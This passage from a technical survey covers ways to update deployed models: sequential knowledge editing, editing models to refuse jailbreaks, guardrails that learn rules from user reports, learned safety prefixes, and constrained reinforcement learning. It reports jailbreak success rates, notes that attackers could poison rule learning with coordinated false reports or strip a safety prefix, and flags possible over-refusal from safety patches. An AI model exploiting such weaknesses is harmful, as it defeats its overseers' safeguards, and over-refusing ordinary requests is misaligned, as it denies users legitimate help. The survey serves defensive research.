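|---|---|---|
| Ignores history | r_t k_tᵀ(k_tk_tᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹ | Proportional to t |
| Regularised by history | r_t k_tᵀA_t⁻¹ | Proportional to 1 + log t |
| Equivalent to one joint batch | (r_t − (W_{t−1} − W₀)k_t) k_tᵀA_t⁻¹ | Constant |

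The batch-equivalent editor measures r_t against the original model, then subtracts the change that earlier edits made to the new key's output. After every edit, the weights are the same as if the developer had calculated all the edits together. The editor needs the original weights and the matrix A_t, but not a list of earlier edits. The equivalence is exact only for a single layer, or for several layers with independent targets, and rounding errors can still accumulate.

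The researchers made 10,000 edits, one at a time, to each of four models. Editors that ignore history typically deteriorated within a few hundred edits, while those regularised by history lasted for thousands. The batch-equivalent version of MEMIT gave these results on Qwen3-8B, using two standard collections of facts, CounterFact and ZsRE:

| Edits | CounterFact: reliability | Generality | Locality | ZsRE: reliability | Generality | Locality |
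|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8% | 54.4% | 11.3% | 94.8% | 89.1% | 38.2% |
| 5,000 | 95.7% | 51.6% | 9.9% | 93.4% | 86.7% | 37.8% |
| 10,000 | 91.3% | 49.0% | 8.8% | 90.9% | 84.5% | 37.2% |

The edits lasted very well, and the model's MMLU score fell only from 72.5% to 70.5% between 1,000 and 10,000 CounterFact edits. But locality was already poor after 1,000 edits, when the model preserved only 11.3% of its original outputs on CounterFact's locality test, although the paper describes performance as high on all three scores. Scores on general benchmarks can stay almost level while many individual answers change, so they are a poor guide to whether an edit changed only what it was meant to.

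The bounds on weight growth explain the ranking of the editors better than they explain collapse. In the history-regularised version of MEMIT, the weights grew sharply at around 6,000 edits, just as its scores fell. A logarithmic bound rises by less than a third between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, too little to explain that growth. A more likely cause is feedback, in which larger weights produce larger gaps r_t, which then produce larger edits. The bounds assume that keys and gaps stay limited in size, but Liu, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that those limits can grow with the weights.

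### Fitting all the edits together

RLSEdit, which Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation*, also fits all the edits jointly. It minimises

Σᵢ‖Wkᵢ − vᵢ‖² + λ²‖W − W₀‖² + μ²‖WK₀ − V₀‖²,

where V₀ holds the old values. The second term limits the total movement of the weights, and the third preserves old knowledge. Solving this from scratch after each edit would be slow, so the method uses recursive least squares:

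1. Before the first edit, compute C = (λ²I + μ²K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹.
2. For a new pair (k, v), compute the current error e = v − Wk.
3. Replace C by C − Ckkᵀ C/(1 + kᵀCk), which adds the new key to the protected set without inverting a large matrix.
4. Replace W by W + e kᵀC, using the new C.

Each edit takes the same amount of work however many came before it. Apart from the λ² term, the recursion is algebraically the same as the batch-equivalent editor's.

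After 10,000 CounterFact edits on Llama-3-8B, RLSEdit's reliability was 89.9%, against 66.8% for AlphaEdit. On Qwen2.5-7B the two were almost level, at 94.5% and 94.1%, and AlphaEdit had slightly better generality and locality. ROME and MEMIT scored 1.5% and 1.0% on ZsRE. Their CounterFact scores on Llama were much higher, at 47.6% and 49.7%, probably because that test checks only whether the new answer is more likely than the old one, which a broken model gets right about half the time.

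RLSEdit still forgets earlier edits. After 10,000 edits, it retained 81.3% of the first 4,000 but only 71.2% of the first 500. Its objective weights old and new edits equally, so the forgetting must come from something the objective leaves out. Perhaps the keys recorded for early edits no longer match those the edited model produces.

The number of separate updates seems to matter more than the number of facts. Wang, Lyu and colleagues applied their 10,000 edits in 100 batches of 100, and AlphaEdit kept 70.0% reliability on ZsRE. When Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues edited the same model and dataset one fact at a time, AlphaEdit had fallen to 2% by 7,000 edits. A developer who can wait and batch corrections should therefore keep many more of them working with the same editor.

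### Keeping edits to a steady size

UltraEdit, from Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), controls the size of updates instead of storing old keys. It doesn't need to identify a subject or search for a target value:

1. Run the model forwards and backwards on each new fact, and record the key h and the gradient g at the chosen layer.
2. Update a running mean and standard deviation for every entry of h and g, covering all edits so far.
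3. Subtract the mean from each entry and divide by the standard deviation, giving h̃ and g̃.
4. Set the desired change in the layer's output to −η‖h̃‖²g̃, where η controls the strength of the edit.
5. Find the weight change that best produces these output changes for the whole batch, by regularised least squares.

*More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls steps 2 and 3 Lifelong Normalization. RLEdit uses the same normalisation but passes the results through a separately trained network before solving for the update. In tests on Llama-3-8B with 20,000 edits in 200 batches, both editors remained effective with normalisation and collapsed without it. Early edits also helped later ones, as the editors did better on the second half of the series after making the first half than when they skipped it.

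Ma and colleagues explain this as a stabilising loop. More edits give better estimates of the typical gradient, better estimates keep each update small and nearly perpendicular to the others, and small updates keep the gradients from drifting. The proof assumes that the drift fades over time, which is close to assuming the stability it is meant to explain. In their measurements, drift did fall quickly and stay low. Their editor, StableEdit, makes some practice edits before the real series begins so that its estimates are already good.

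UltraEdit's least-squares step does not protect a list of earlier keys, yet Gu and colleagues report high accuracy after as many as two million edits. Controlling the size of updates may therefore matter as much as tracking which keys to protect. UltraEdit can also edit a model with 7 billion parameters on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

### Keeping edits in side storage

Another group of editors leaves the original weights alone. GRACE keeps a codebook of stored activations and inserts one when a prompt closely matches an edited prompt. WISE keeps edits in a second memory and decides for each prompt which memory to use. MEMOIR adds a new matrix beside one layer, initially full of zeros, and works as follows:

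1. For each edited prompt, find the 4,096 largest of the layer's 14,336 input activations. Shuffle their positions in a fixed way to get a mask.
2. Train only the columns of the new matrix that the mask selects, and store the mask.
3. When a user sends a prompt, compute its mask and find the stored mask that overlaps with it most.
4. If the overlap is above a threshold, add the output of that edit's columns. Otherwise use the original layer alone.

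The shuffle moves edits away from the most active inputs, where they would be most likely to interfere with each other. Similar questions still get similar masks, which is how a reworded question finds its edit. Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues compared these methods on Llama-3-8B with ZsRE facts, one edit at a time:

| Method | 1,000 edits: reliability | Generality | Locality | 15,000 edits: reliability | Generality | Locality |
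|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| WISE | 0.66 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| GRACE | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| MEMOIR | 0.94 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

GRACE almost never loses an edit or disturbs another answer, but its edits are closely tied to the exact wording of each question. After 15,000 edits, its generality score for reworded questions was only 0.28. That may be acceptable for correcting one standard query, but GRACE would be nearly useless against jailbreaks because an attacker can reword the request. MEMOIR handles most rewordings, but it loses some edits and changes a few unrelated answers.

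MEMOIR's locality depends on the matching step. Removing that step lowered locality after 1,000 edits from 1.00 to 0.68. Each edit's mask covers more than a quarter of the matrix, so edits share columns. After 15,000 edits, the average column belongs to about 4,300 of them, and this overlap probably explains the slow decline in reliability.

Side storage also has practical drawbacks. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* that standard software for serving models often can't run the extra modules, and that storage and search times grow with the number of edits.

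### From facts to safety behaviour

A fact usually has a named subject and a short answer, whereas refusal behaviour has to apply to requests that may have no words in common. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (2024) points out that earlier editing methods change a single word or phrase, while a safe answer depends on the meaning of the whole request. *Adaptive Detoxification* (2025) adds that methods for editing facts rely on specific entities to find where to edit, and a harmful request may not contain one.

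*DELMAN* (Wang, Weng and colleagues, 2025) gets round this by treating dangerous words as subjects. GPT-4 picks these words out of 200 HarmBench requests and writes five sentences around each. The method averages the word's keys over these sentences, then searches for a value that makes the model reply "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that." A KL penalty keeps the model's answers to questions such as "What is a bomb?" close to the originals. The method computes the weight change with MEMIT's closed-form formula.

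The table gives average attack success rates (ASRs) under three kinds of jailbreak, together with scores on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation. LED, another defence, fine-tunes selected layers.

| Defence | Vicuna-7B: ASR | MT-Bench | Llama-2-7B: ASR | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 6.77 | 23.2% | 6.89 |
| Safety fine-tuning with LoRA | 23.2% | 5.64 | 8.6% | 6.90 |
| LED | 8.8% | 3.70 | 2.6% | 5.80 |
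| DELMAN | 6.7% | 6.84 | 0.1% | 6.31 |

These are strong results, but the edits were not narrow. Editing only the words from chemical and biological requests also made the model refuse more requests for misinformation, apparently because harmful words of different kinds have similar keys. This spillover is useful when the other requests are harmful, but it could also reach harmless ones, and neither MT-Bench nor the seven other task datasets would reveal a rise in over-refusal. Wang, Weng and colleagues also tested four successive edits, one for each category of harm, and none undid an earlier one.

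A slightly longer series of edits went much worse. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) edited six models to refuse ten harmful requests, one request at a time, using DINM, an editor designed for this purpose. They counted both unsafe and meaninglessly repetitive replies as failures. Failures fell steadily only in Llama-2-7B. Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B became severely repetitive, and in Ministral-8B the edits interfered with each other and unsafe replies increased. Qwen2-7B improved at first but got worse after eight edits. The researchers tested only one order of edits, though a dependable method should work regardless of the order.

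Counting repetitive replies matters because safety classifiers usually miss them. Answering a question about robbing a cash machine with "Car. Car. Car." is useless but not unsafe. In a separate test with 50 requests and strong edits, DINM eliminated most unsafe replies, but Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Ministral-8B produced almost nothing except repetition. Edits made in English also mostly failed to protect the models in other languages, with Qwen2-7B the main exception.

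The published series of safety edits are about a thousand times shorter than the longest series of fact edits reported by Liu, Liu and colleagues, and most of the safety series failed. The editing methods may explain part of the difference. DINM fine-tunes a chosen region of the model, and none of these safety experiments used RLSEdit, Lifelong Normalization or MEMOIR. Those methods might preserve refusals for longer, but they would still need a key that covers all the ways of asking for something harmful.

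There is also some evidence that ordinary fact edits weaken safety, but it is limited and mostly old. Li and colleagues found that a few dozen edits lowered Llama-2-7B's scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and ToxiGen, a test of recognising toxic statements. With many editing methods, the scores rose again at 100 edits, which Li and colleagues attribute to severe damage to the model's knowledge. Neither test measures whether the model complies with harmful requests. *Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind* (2024) examined replies more directly and found that 4.7% of responses to one set of dangerous questions changed from ethical to unethical after editing. The thesis *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) tests its safety method on a ROME-edited Llama-2 because of continuing concern about such hidden harms.

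These safety studies used older editors, which also damage general ability within dozens or hundreds of edits. Newer editors preserve that ability much better, but the benchmarks that show this cover language, knowledge, maths and code, not refusals. Many individual answers changed in the 10,000-edit experiment, so a developer who corrects thousands of facts this way should measure attack success and over-refusal again, even if every edit worked and the general scores haven't changed.

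## Changing behaviour without changing the weights

A developer can also put the update in a separate component and leave the model's weights unchanged. The component might be a filter that checks the model's actions or a prefix placed before every prompt. It sits outside the network, unlike the side memory where editors such as MEMOIR keep their changes. The developer can test the component separately, limit where it applies and remove it without retraining the model. It can still cause regressions, because a filter may block the wrong requests and a prefix affects every answer.

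### Learning rules from user reports

A guardrail is a program, often a small language model, that checks a request or a proposed action and either allows or refuses it. Its developer can't foresee every local norm. Whether an assistant may tell a colleague about a client's insurance, for example, depends on whether the colleague needs to know. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, keep the guardrail's weights fixed and store users' corrections as written rules:

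1. The guardrail handles a day's requests. Users report its mistakes, with the decision they think was right.
2. A stronger language model reads the day's reports and writes up to three broad rules, each recommending "allow" or "refuse". One such rule lets people in confidential jobs share public information.
3. The system merges rules with similar meanings and adds up the evidence for and against each.
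4. It groups similar past cases. If a group contains both "allow" and "refuse" decisions, it writes local rules describing how the two sets of cases differ. In one example, telling others that a friend had attended a lecture was acceptable for an ordinary public lecture but not for an event held by a fringe group.
5. For each new request, it adds up to two broad and two local rules to the guardrail's prompt. Broad rules must first pass a confidence gate. If no rules remain, the guardrail decides as it originally would.

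The gate depends on how many reports support a rule (s) and how many contradict it (c). LiSA starts by treating every accuracy between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so after the reports the rule's accuracy has the distribution Beta(1 + s, 1 + c). The rule passes if the 5th percentile of this distribution is at least 0.55. With no contradictions, the percentile is

0.05^(1/(s+1)),

which is 0.22 after one report, 0.549 after four and 0.607 after five. A rule therefore needs five supporting reports, or seven if one report contradicts it. A gate based on the simple success rate would trust a rule with one success out of one as much as a rule with 50 out of 50.

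The gate is less strict than it looks. The proved limit on a passing rule's expected error is (1 − 0.55) + 0.05, or 50%, although the estimated error for a rule with five supporting reports and no contradictions is about 14%. The initial counts are also crude, because the system counts as support for a new rule every report from that day with the same correct decision, even if the report was about something else. A rule drawn from one case could therefore pass on its first day.

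Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on two sets of privacy decisions, PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+, and on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents. They simulated 50 requests a day for ten days on the privacy sets and 60 a day for five days on AgentHarm, and reversed some of the reported corrections to imitate mistaken users. The table gives F1 scores on separate test cases after the last day, averaged over the three benchmarks. F1 for refusals combines the share of a guardrail's refusals that are correct with the share of the cases needing refusal that it refuses. The scores here average this with the F1 for "allow" decisions, and a perfect score is 1.

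| Method | What it stores | No false reports | 10% false | 20% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed guardrail | Nothing | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| AGrail | A checklist | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| Synapse | Past cases | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| ReasoningBank | Broad rules | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | Broad and local rules | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

Local rules matter most when the reports are accurate. Removing them lowered LiSA's score to 0.931, while removing the gate lowered it only to 0.959. With 20% false reports, the score without the gate was 0.854, no better than ReasoningBank's. The quality of the rule writer also matters. The score with accurate reports fell to 0.915 when the small guardrail model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote the rules itself.

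Real reports would probably be harder to learn from. The simulated users reported every mistake, but real users are more likely to notice a blocked request than a leak, which would push the rules towards permissiveness. The false reports in the simulation were also random, whereas an attacker could send several that all supported the same harmful rule. Local rules don't pass through the gate, so a single false report can create one if it concerns a case similar to a correctly reported case.

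### Retraining a separate guardrail

Written rules may not help against a new kind of attack. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, point out that an unfamiliar form of attack matches none of the existing rules, and that a memory can store only attacks that have already occurred. They describe a system at Sangfor, a security company, that retrains the guardrail instead. The guardrail is a separate model with 1.7 billion parameters, so the main language model stays fixed.

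When the company's security team confirms a new threat, language models write roughly 4,000 related examples, some harmful and some harmless. The system keeps 50% to 70% of them, including all those that the current guardrail misclassifies or classifies with low confidence. It then trains a new guardrail from the same base model on the examples kept from every round so far. Because each guardrail starts from the base model, a failed round has no lasting effect. The new version goes live only if it scores at least 95 out of 100 (F1) on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one.

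Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. Ming and colleagues studied six of them in detail, and each took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. The first of these threats was harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese. The guardrail scored 96.7 on it after the first round and 96.2 after the sixth, and its scores on general safety benchmarks held steady. This is unusually good evidence because the updates went into a live product. But the five-point limit is measured against the previous version, so scores could still fall gradually over a longer series of updates. The security team confirms each threat, which makes the system harder to poison with false reports. LiSA has no such check.

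### A learned prefix as a patch

A language model converts each token of a prompt into a vector before processing it. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) place 50 extra vectors before the prompt's vectors and train only those 50, which form the patch. They don't have to correspond to any words. For Llama-2-7B, each has 4,096 entries, so the patch contains 204,800 numbers, about 0.003% of the model's parameter count. The patch file takes up 4.7 MB, compared with 13 GB for the model.

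The prefix starts as the vectors of a short written instruction to be safe. The developer first trains it to make the model reproduce a safer model's answers, then trains it on pairs of answers in which the safer model's answer is labelled better than the original model's. The developer needs the safer model's answers but not its weights, and training took about 1.7 hours.

The table shows how a patch against toxic language affected three models. Toxicity is the share of provocative prompts for which at least one of five continuations was toxic. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is according to another language model, and higher values usually mean less fluent writing.

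| Model | Toxic: before | Toxic: after | MMLU: before | MMLU: after | Perplexity: before | Perplexity: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 92.5% | 18.3% | 45.7% | 45.1% | 8.8 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 85.8% | 23.3% | 66.0% | 65.9% | 8.2 | 13.9 |
| Aya-23-8B | 88.3% | 1.7% | 49.4% | 44.0% | 8.9 | 13.0 |

The two Llama models kept their general knowledge but wrote less fluently, while Aya-23 lost more than five points on MMLU. A patch against gender bias cut the share of Vicuna-7B's sentences with gendered words from 31% to zero, but it had a side effect that would not show up in these scores. The patched model described almost the same sociable friend who enjoys travelling whether the prompt was about a friend who likes grey or one who likes collecting.

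A third patch restored refusals in versions of Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B that had become too compliant. The attack success rate on HarmBench fell from between 68% and 70% to zero. But Arif and colleagues trained this patch only on harmful requests and refusals, and they didn't measure over-refusal, so the patched models may refuse harmless requests too. For all three models, the perplexity of the patched model's answers matched that of the safer model to four decimal places, so either both gave the same stock refusals or one set of figures was copied by mistake.

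### Combining patches

Patches interfere with each other even though they are separate files. Arif and colleagues tried several ways of adding a toxicity patch and then a gender-bias patch to Llama-2-7B. These tests used 25 continuations per prompt, so the toxicity figures are higher than those above.

| Patches in use | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Sentences with gendered words |
|---|---|---|
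| None | 100% | 66% |
| Toxicity patch alone | 43% | 70% |
| Average of the two patches | 100% | 60% |
| Toxicity patch frozen, bias patch added after it | 83% | 15% |
| One patch trained on toxicity, then bias, with replay | 58% | 3% |

In the fourth row, the toxicity patch was unchanged but lost most of its effect, because the model processes both prefixes together. Updates that are stored separately can therefore still interfere with each other. Adding a third patch, for harmful requests, raised the toxicity figure to 93%. With one patch trained on all three problems in turn, the figure rose to 85%. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that developers can combine patches simply by joining them end to end.

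### Shields for reinforcement learning agents

A shield is a filter between a reinforcement learning agent and its environment. The agent proposes an action, and the shield lets it through unless it would break a formal specification, in which case the shield substitutes a permitted action. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues (2018) brought shields to deep reinforcement learning, according to *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025).

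The specification has the form

assumptions about the environment → guarantees about the agent.

One of their examples is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. There are two guarantees:

- always (high water → pump on at the next step)
- always (methane → pump off at the next step)

The guarantees conflict if high water and methane occur together, so the specification assumes that they never do. Software then computes the winning region, which is the set of states from which the agent can keep every guarantee for as long as the assumptions hold. The shield blocks actions that could take the agent out of this region. Checking only the next step would not be enough, because a submarine that still has oxygen may already be too deep to surface before it runs out.

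A fixed shield offers no protection once an assumption fails. Georgescu and colleagues therefore built an adaptive shield that repairs its specification:

1. A checker compares every step with the assumptions. If one fails, the system pauses the agent.
2. A learning program weakens the assumptions just enough to permit what happened.
3. A second program checks whether the agent can still keep all the guarantees. If so, it builds a new shield.
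4. If not, it works out how the environment could force a violation. The learning program uses this counterexample to weaken the guarantees, and the two programs repeat the process until the guarantees are achievable.

In the mine, the repair drops the assumption and changes the first guarantee to "if the water is high and there is no methane, the pump is on". The researchers trained agents while the original assumption held, then tested them in a mine where that assumption could fail. In the table, rewards closer to zero are better. The fixed shield enforces both guarantees where it can and otherwise lets the agent's action through. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian train the policy itself to stay within safety limits.

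| Controller | Reward in the test | Episodes that kept the repaired guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules from the original specification | −821 | 0% |
| Fixed rules from the repaired specification | −1,018 | 100% |
| Agent without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| Agent with a fixed shield | −747 | 0% |
| Agent with the adaptive shield | −765 | 100% |
| CPO | −780 | 1% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | −691 | 1% |

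The second experiment used the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface for oxygen. During the test, oxygen ran out twice as fast once it fell to a certain level. The fixed shield almost never prevented the submarine from running out. The adaptive shield always did, and averaged a reward of 59. A shield built in advance from the repaired specification was equally safe and averaged 76, but the difference could be chance because each method had only five training runs. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian were also safe here but averaged only 20 and 22.

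The Seaquest repair was easier than it sounds because the full specification already described the faster rate, together with assumptions that it would never begin. The repair deleted one of those assumptions and dropped the goals of rescuing divers at the two deepest levels. This shows that the method can handle a failure its designers described in advance, but it is weaker evidence that the method can handle failures nobody foresaw. The method needs an environment that engineers can describe in a limited number of discrete states, and repairs can be slow for large specifications.

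Georgescu and colleagues prove that each repair is sound, but their proof applies to the new guarantees, which are never stronger than the old ones and may be weaker. The mine's two formulas don't encode that an explosion is worse than a flood, so weakening the methane rule instead could also have made the specification achievable. Engineers have to mark which guarantees the software must never weaken. Otherwise, a long series of repairs could erode the safety specification even though every repair was formally correct.

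### Removing the component

Some components leave a readable record, besides being easy to withdraw. LiSA's rules are plain sentences with counts of the evidence, and the adaptive shield logs which assumption failed and what it changed. A learned prefix is harder to inspect because it is a list of numbers.

The component can itself be faulty. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes a small program to detect each new risk. A language model judged that, on average, more than 20% of the new programs contained security vulnerabilities. For programming tasks with one model, an automated audit reduced the share from 44.8% to 8.2%.

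Removing the component also brings back the original fault. In Arif and colleagues' jailbreak tests, the three models refused every harmful request with the prefix and complied with every one without it. A company that runs the model on its own servers can always include the prefix, but anyone with the weights can leave it out. In the mine, the adaptive shield still replaced 19% of the agent's actions during the test, so the policy was far from safe without it. This dependence on an added component is the main argument for building safety into the policy itself.

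Removing a component also doesn't always undo its effects. Chen and colleagues note that a guardrail update can affect the evidence used for later updates. If a faulty rule blocks a type of harmless request for a month, the next training set may contain no successful answers to such requests, and deleting the rule won't add them. Developers therefore need to record which version of each component was active when they collected their data.

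## Limiting each step in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes a policy through a long series of small steps, and a developer can limit the size of each one. Step size matters more here than in supervised training because the policy determines what data it learns from. The further a step moves the policy, the less useful the old data are for predicting the result. For example, if a delivery robot learns to prefer a shorter route, it enters corridors that the old policy never visited and that the existing data don't cover.

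### The worst case for one step

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, calculated how much harm one step can do. Their algorithm, CPO, uses these quantities:

- J(π) is the average total reward under policy π. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where γ, the discount factor, is below 1.
- J_C(π) is the same total for a cost, such as 1 for every step in an unsafe state. The developer sets a ceiling d on it.
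- The advantage A(s, a) is the extra total reward from taking action a in state s and then following the old policy, compared with following the old policy throughout. A_C(s, a) is the equivalent for cost.
- δ is the largest KL divergence allowed between the new policy and the old one, averaged over the states that the old policy visits.

From the current policy π_k, CPO looks for the new policy π that will

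maximise the average of A(s, a)

subject to J_C(π_k) + (average of A_C(s, a)) / (1 − γ) ≤ d

and average KL(π ‖ π_k) ≤ δ.

The set of policies within the KL limit is the trust region. The averages use states from the old policy and actions from the new one, so they contain an error, because the new policy will visit different states. Achiam and colleagues proved that the KL limit also limits this error. In the worst case,

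J(π_{k+1}) ≥ J(π_k) − √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)².

The new policy's actions have an average advantage in each state, and ε is the largest absolute value of that average across all states. ε_C is the same quantity for cost. The factor (1 − γ) appears twice because a change in behaviour affects both the cost of every later step and which states the agent reaches.

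With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, √0.02 × 0.99 / 0.0001 is about 1,400, so the cost could exceed its ceiling by 1,400 ε_C. If the cost of each step is between 0 and 1, the total can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. With a ceiling of 10, the excess can therefore never be more than 90, and the guarantee adds no information once ε_C reaches 0.064. A single state where the new policy's choice adds one unit of cost makes ε_C at least 1, however rarely the agent visits that state. To guarantee an excess of at most 1 when ε_C is 1, the developer would have to cut δ to about 0.000000005, and training would make almost no progress. In practice, smaller steps usually reduce ε_C too, so this calculation somewhat overstates the problem.

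The reward bound limits how much reward each policy can lose relative to the previous one, so the total loss over k steps could reach 1,400 kε, or the largest possible loss if that is smaller. The cost bound is relative to the same ceiling d at every step, so its worst case does not grow with k, provided that each step satisfies the estimated constraint.

The KL limit alone doesn't prevent gradual drift. With δ = 0.01, one step can lower the refusal rate on a request from 90% to 85.5%, and seven steps within this limit can bring it below 50%.

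CPO performs far better than its guarantee suggests. Achiam and colleagues trained simulated robots to run in a wide circle without leaving a narrower safe zone, or to collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to its limit in every environment. It shortens each proposed step until the estimated cost is within the limit. If the policy is already so far over the limit that no permitted step would satisfy it, CPO takes a step aimed only at reducing cost. In most of the tests, the researchers also added the estimated probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost. This extra margin almost completely offset the algorithm's approximation errors.

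### Lagrange multipliers and gradual correction

A simpler approach subtracts a penalty for cost from the reward, but the right penalty size is hard to guess. When a simulated four-legged robot had to run in a circle, a penalty coefficient of 1 led to enormous costs, while a coefficient of 5 stopped it from learning to earn any reward.

Lagrangian methods adjust the coefficient during training. The policy maximises J(π) − ν(J_C(π) − d), and after each step the multiplier ν changes to

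ν ← max(0, ν + α(J_C(π) − d)),

where α sets how fast it adjusts. With α = 0.05, a policy with a cost of 30 and a ceiling of 10 raises ν by 1. The multiplier goes on rising until the cost falls below the ceiling, and by then it may be too high. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, point out that the method reacts only after a violation and may oscillate. In Achiam and colleagues' comparison, the four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, at around the 350th training step. The cost then rose faster than the multiplier could.

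This delay is a nuisance in simulation, but it can be dangerous when a deployed agent learns while in use. Only the final policy has to satisfy the constraint, so users would interact with all the earlier policies that may violate it.

Projection corrects the policy immediately. The algorithm in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) first takes a step that improves reward, then moves to the nearest policy that satisfies the constraint. This depends on knowing where the boundary lies, and early in training the estimates are poor. Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026), in *SafeMPO*, therefore reduce the violation gradually:

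1. Find an improved distribution over actions without requiring that a neural network can represent it. The calculation guarantees that this distribution is closer to the safe set than the current policy is.
2. Train the network to imitate that distribution.
3. Repeat from the new policy.

For example, if each round halved the excess, a cost of 50 with a ceiling of 10 would fall to 30, then 20, then 15. Mattick and colleagues prove that such incremental methods converge to the safe set, and report that even their simplest version matches or beats highly tuned alternatives. In practice, the imitation step might lose some of the improvement, since a network rarely copies its target exactly. *SB-TRPO* (Kanwar, Wagner and Ong, 2025) uses a related idea. Each step must achieve a fixed fraction of the greatest possible cost reduction, and can use the rest of the KL limit to improve reward.

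Gradual correction suits a policy that is still in training and not yet safe. A deployed policy should already be safe, so the main requirement is that it stays safe. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) addresses this by projecting every weight update. If the starting policy is safe and every projection succeeds, every policy along the way is also safe. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, likewise aim for an algorithm that returns a safe policy whenever the developer stops it.

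### Changing the policy only where data support it

All these methods estimate costs from data, but as a policy becomes safer, it produces fewer violations to learn from. The estimates of which states are safe then get worse, and the policy can become less safe again. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) calls this the safety paradox.

High-confidence policy improvement, which Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2015, allows for uncertainty by keeping the old policy unless the data show that the new one is better. The developer selects a new policy using one part of the old policy's records, then estimates its performance from the rest. Each recorded episode receives the weight

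w = product over all steps of π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s),

so that episodes the new policy would produce more often count for more. The developer then calculates a lower confidence limit on the average weighted return and accepts the new policy only if this limit exceeds the old policy's performance.

Suppose the old policy scores 0.78 and the new one an estimated 0.80. If the weighted returns lie between 0 and 1, the simplest 95% lower limit (Hoeffding's inequality) is the estimate minus √(ln 20 / 2n) for n episodes. With 1,000 episodes the limit is 0.761, so the developer keeps the old policy. With 10,000 it is 0.788, so the developer can adopt the new one. But weights can be very large. If the new policy is twice as likely to take each recorded action, a ten-step episode has a weight of 1,024. Long tasks may therefore need far more data than a developer has, unless the two policies are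 almost the same.

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), from Romain Laroche and colleagues in 2019, makes this decision separately for each action in each state. Where the records contain too few examples, the new policy copies the old policy's probability. Suppose the minimum is 50 examples:

| Action | Examples | Estimated value | Old probability | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
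| A | 200 | 0.6 | 50% | 0% |
| B | 120 | 0.7 | 30% | 80% |
| C | 8 | 0.9 | 20% | 20% |

Action C has the highest estimated value, but eight examples aren't enough to trust that estimate, so SPIBB leaves C's probability at 20%. The remaining 80% goes to B, the better of the two well-tested actions. A variant lets the new policy make a rare action less likely but never more likely, which is safer if the old policy sometimes does something dangerous.

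SPIBB's guarantee is relative to the old policy, so it can preserve that policy's faults, as distillation does. Counting examples also works only when the same states recur. Conversations with a language model almost never repeat exactly, so a developer would have to decide which ones are similar enough to count together. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl et al., 2026) presents SOOPER, which also relies on an existing policy but uses it while the agent is acting. The agent explores using a learned model of its environment and falls back on a cautious policy when necessary. Wendl and colleagues prove that this keeps the agent safe throughout learning, and they tested it on real hardware.

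ISAR, an early method for repairing deployed controllers, protects successful outcomes rather than individual actions. In 2024, Pengyuan Lu and colleagues considered controllers that work from some starting states and fail from others. Ordinary retraining on the failures can break the cases that worked. ISAR searches for better weights by simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse result early on to avoid getting stuck. A barrier in its objective blocks changes that would endanger a starting state that already works, and formal verification checks the outcome. They tested it on an underwater vehicle and on a standard problem in which a weak car has to climb a hill. Random search would probably not work for a language model with billions of weights, but small, targeted updates to such a model need the same objective of repairing as many failures as possible without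 causing new ones.

### When the environment changes

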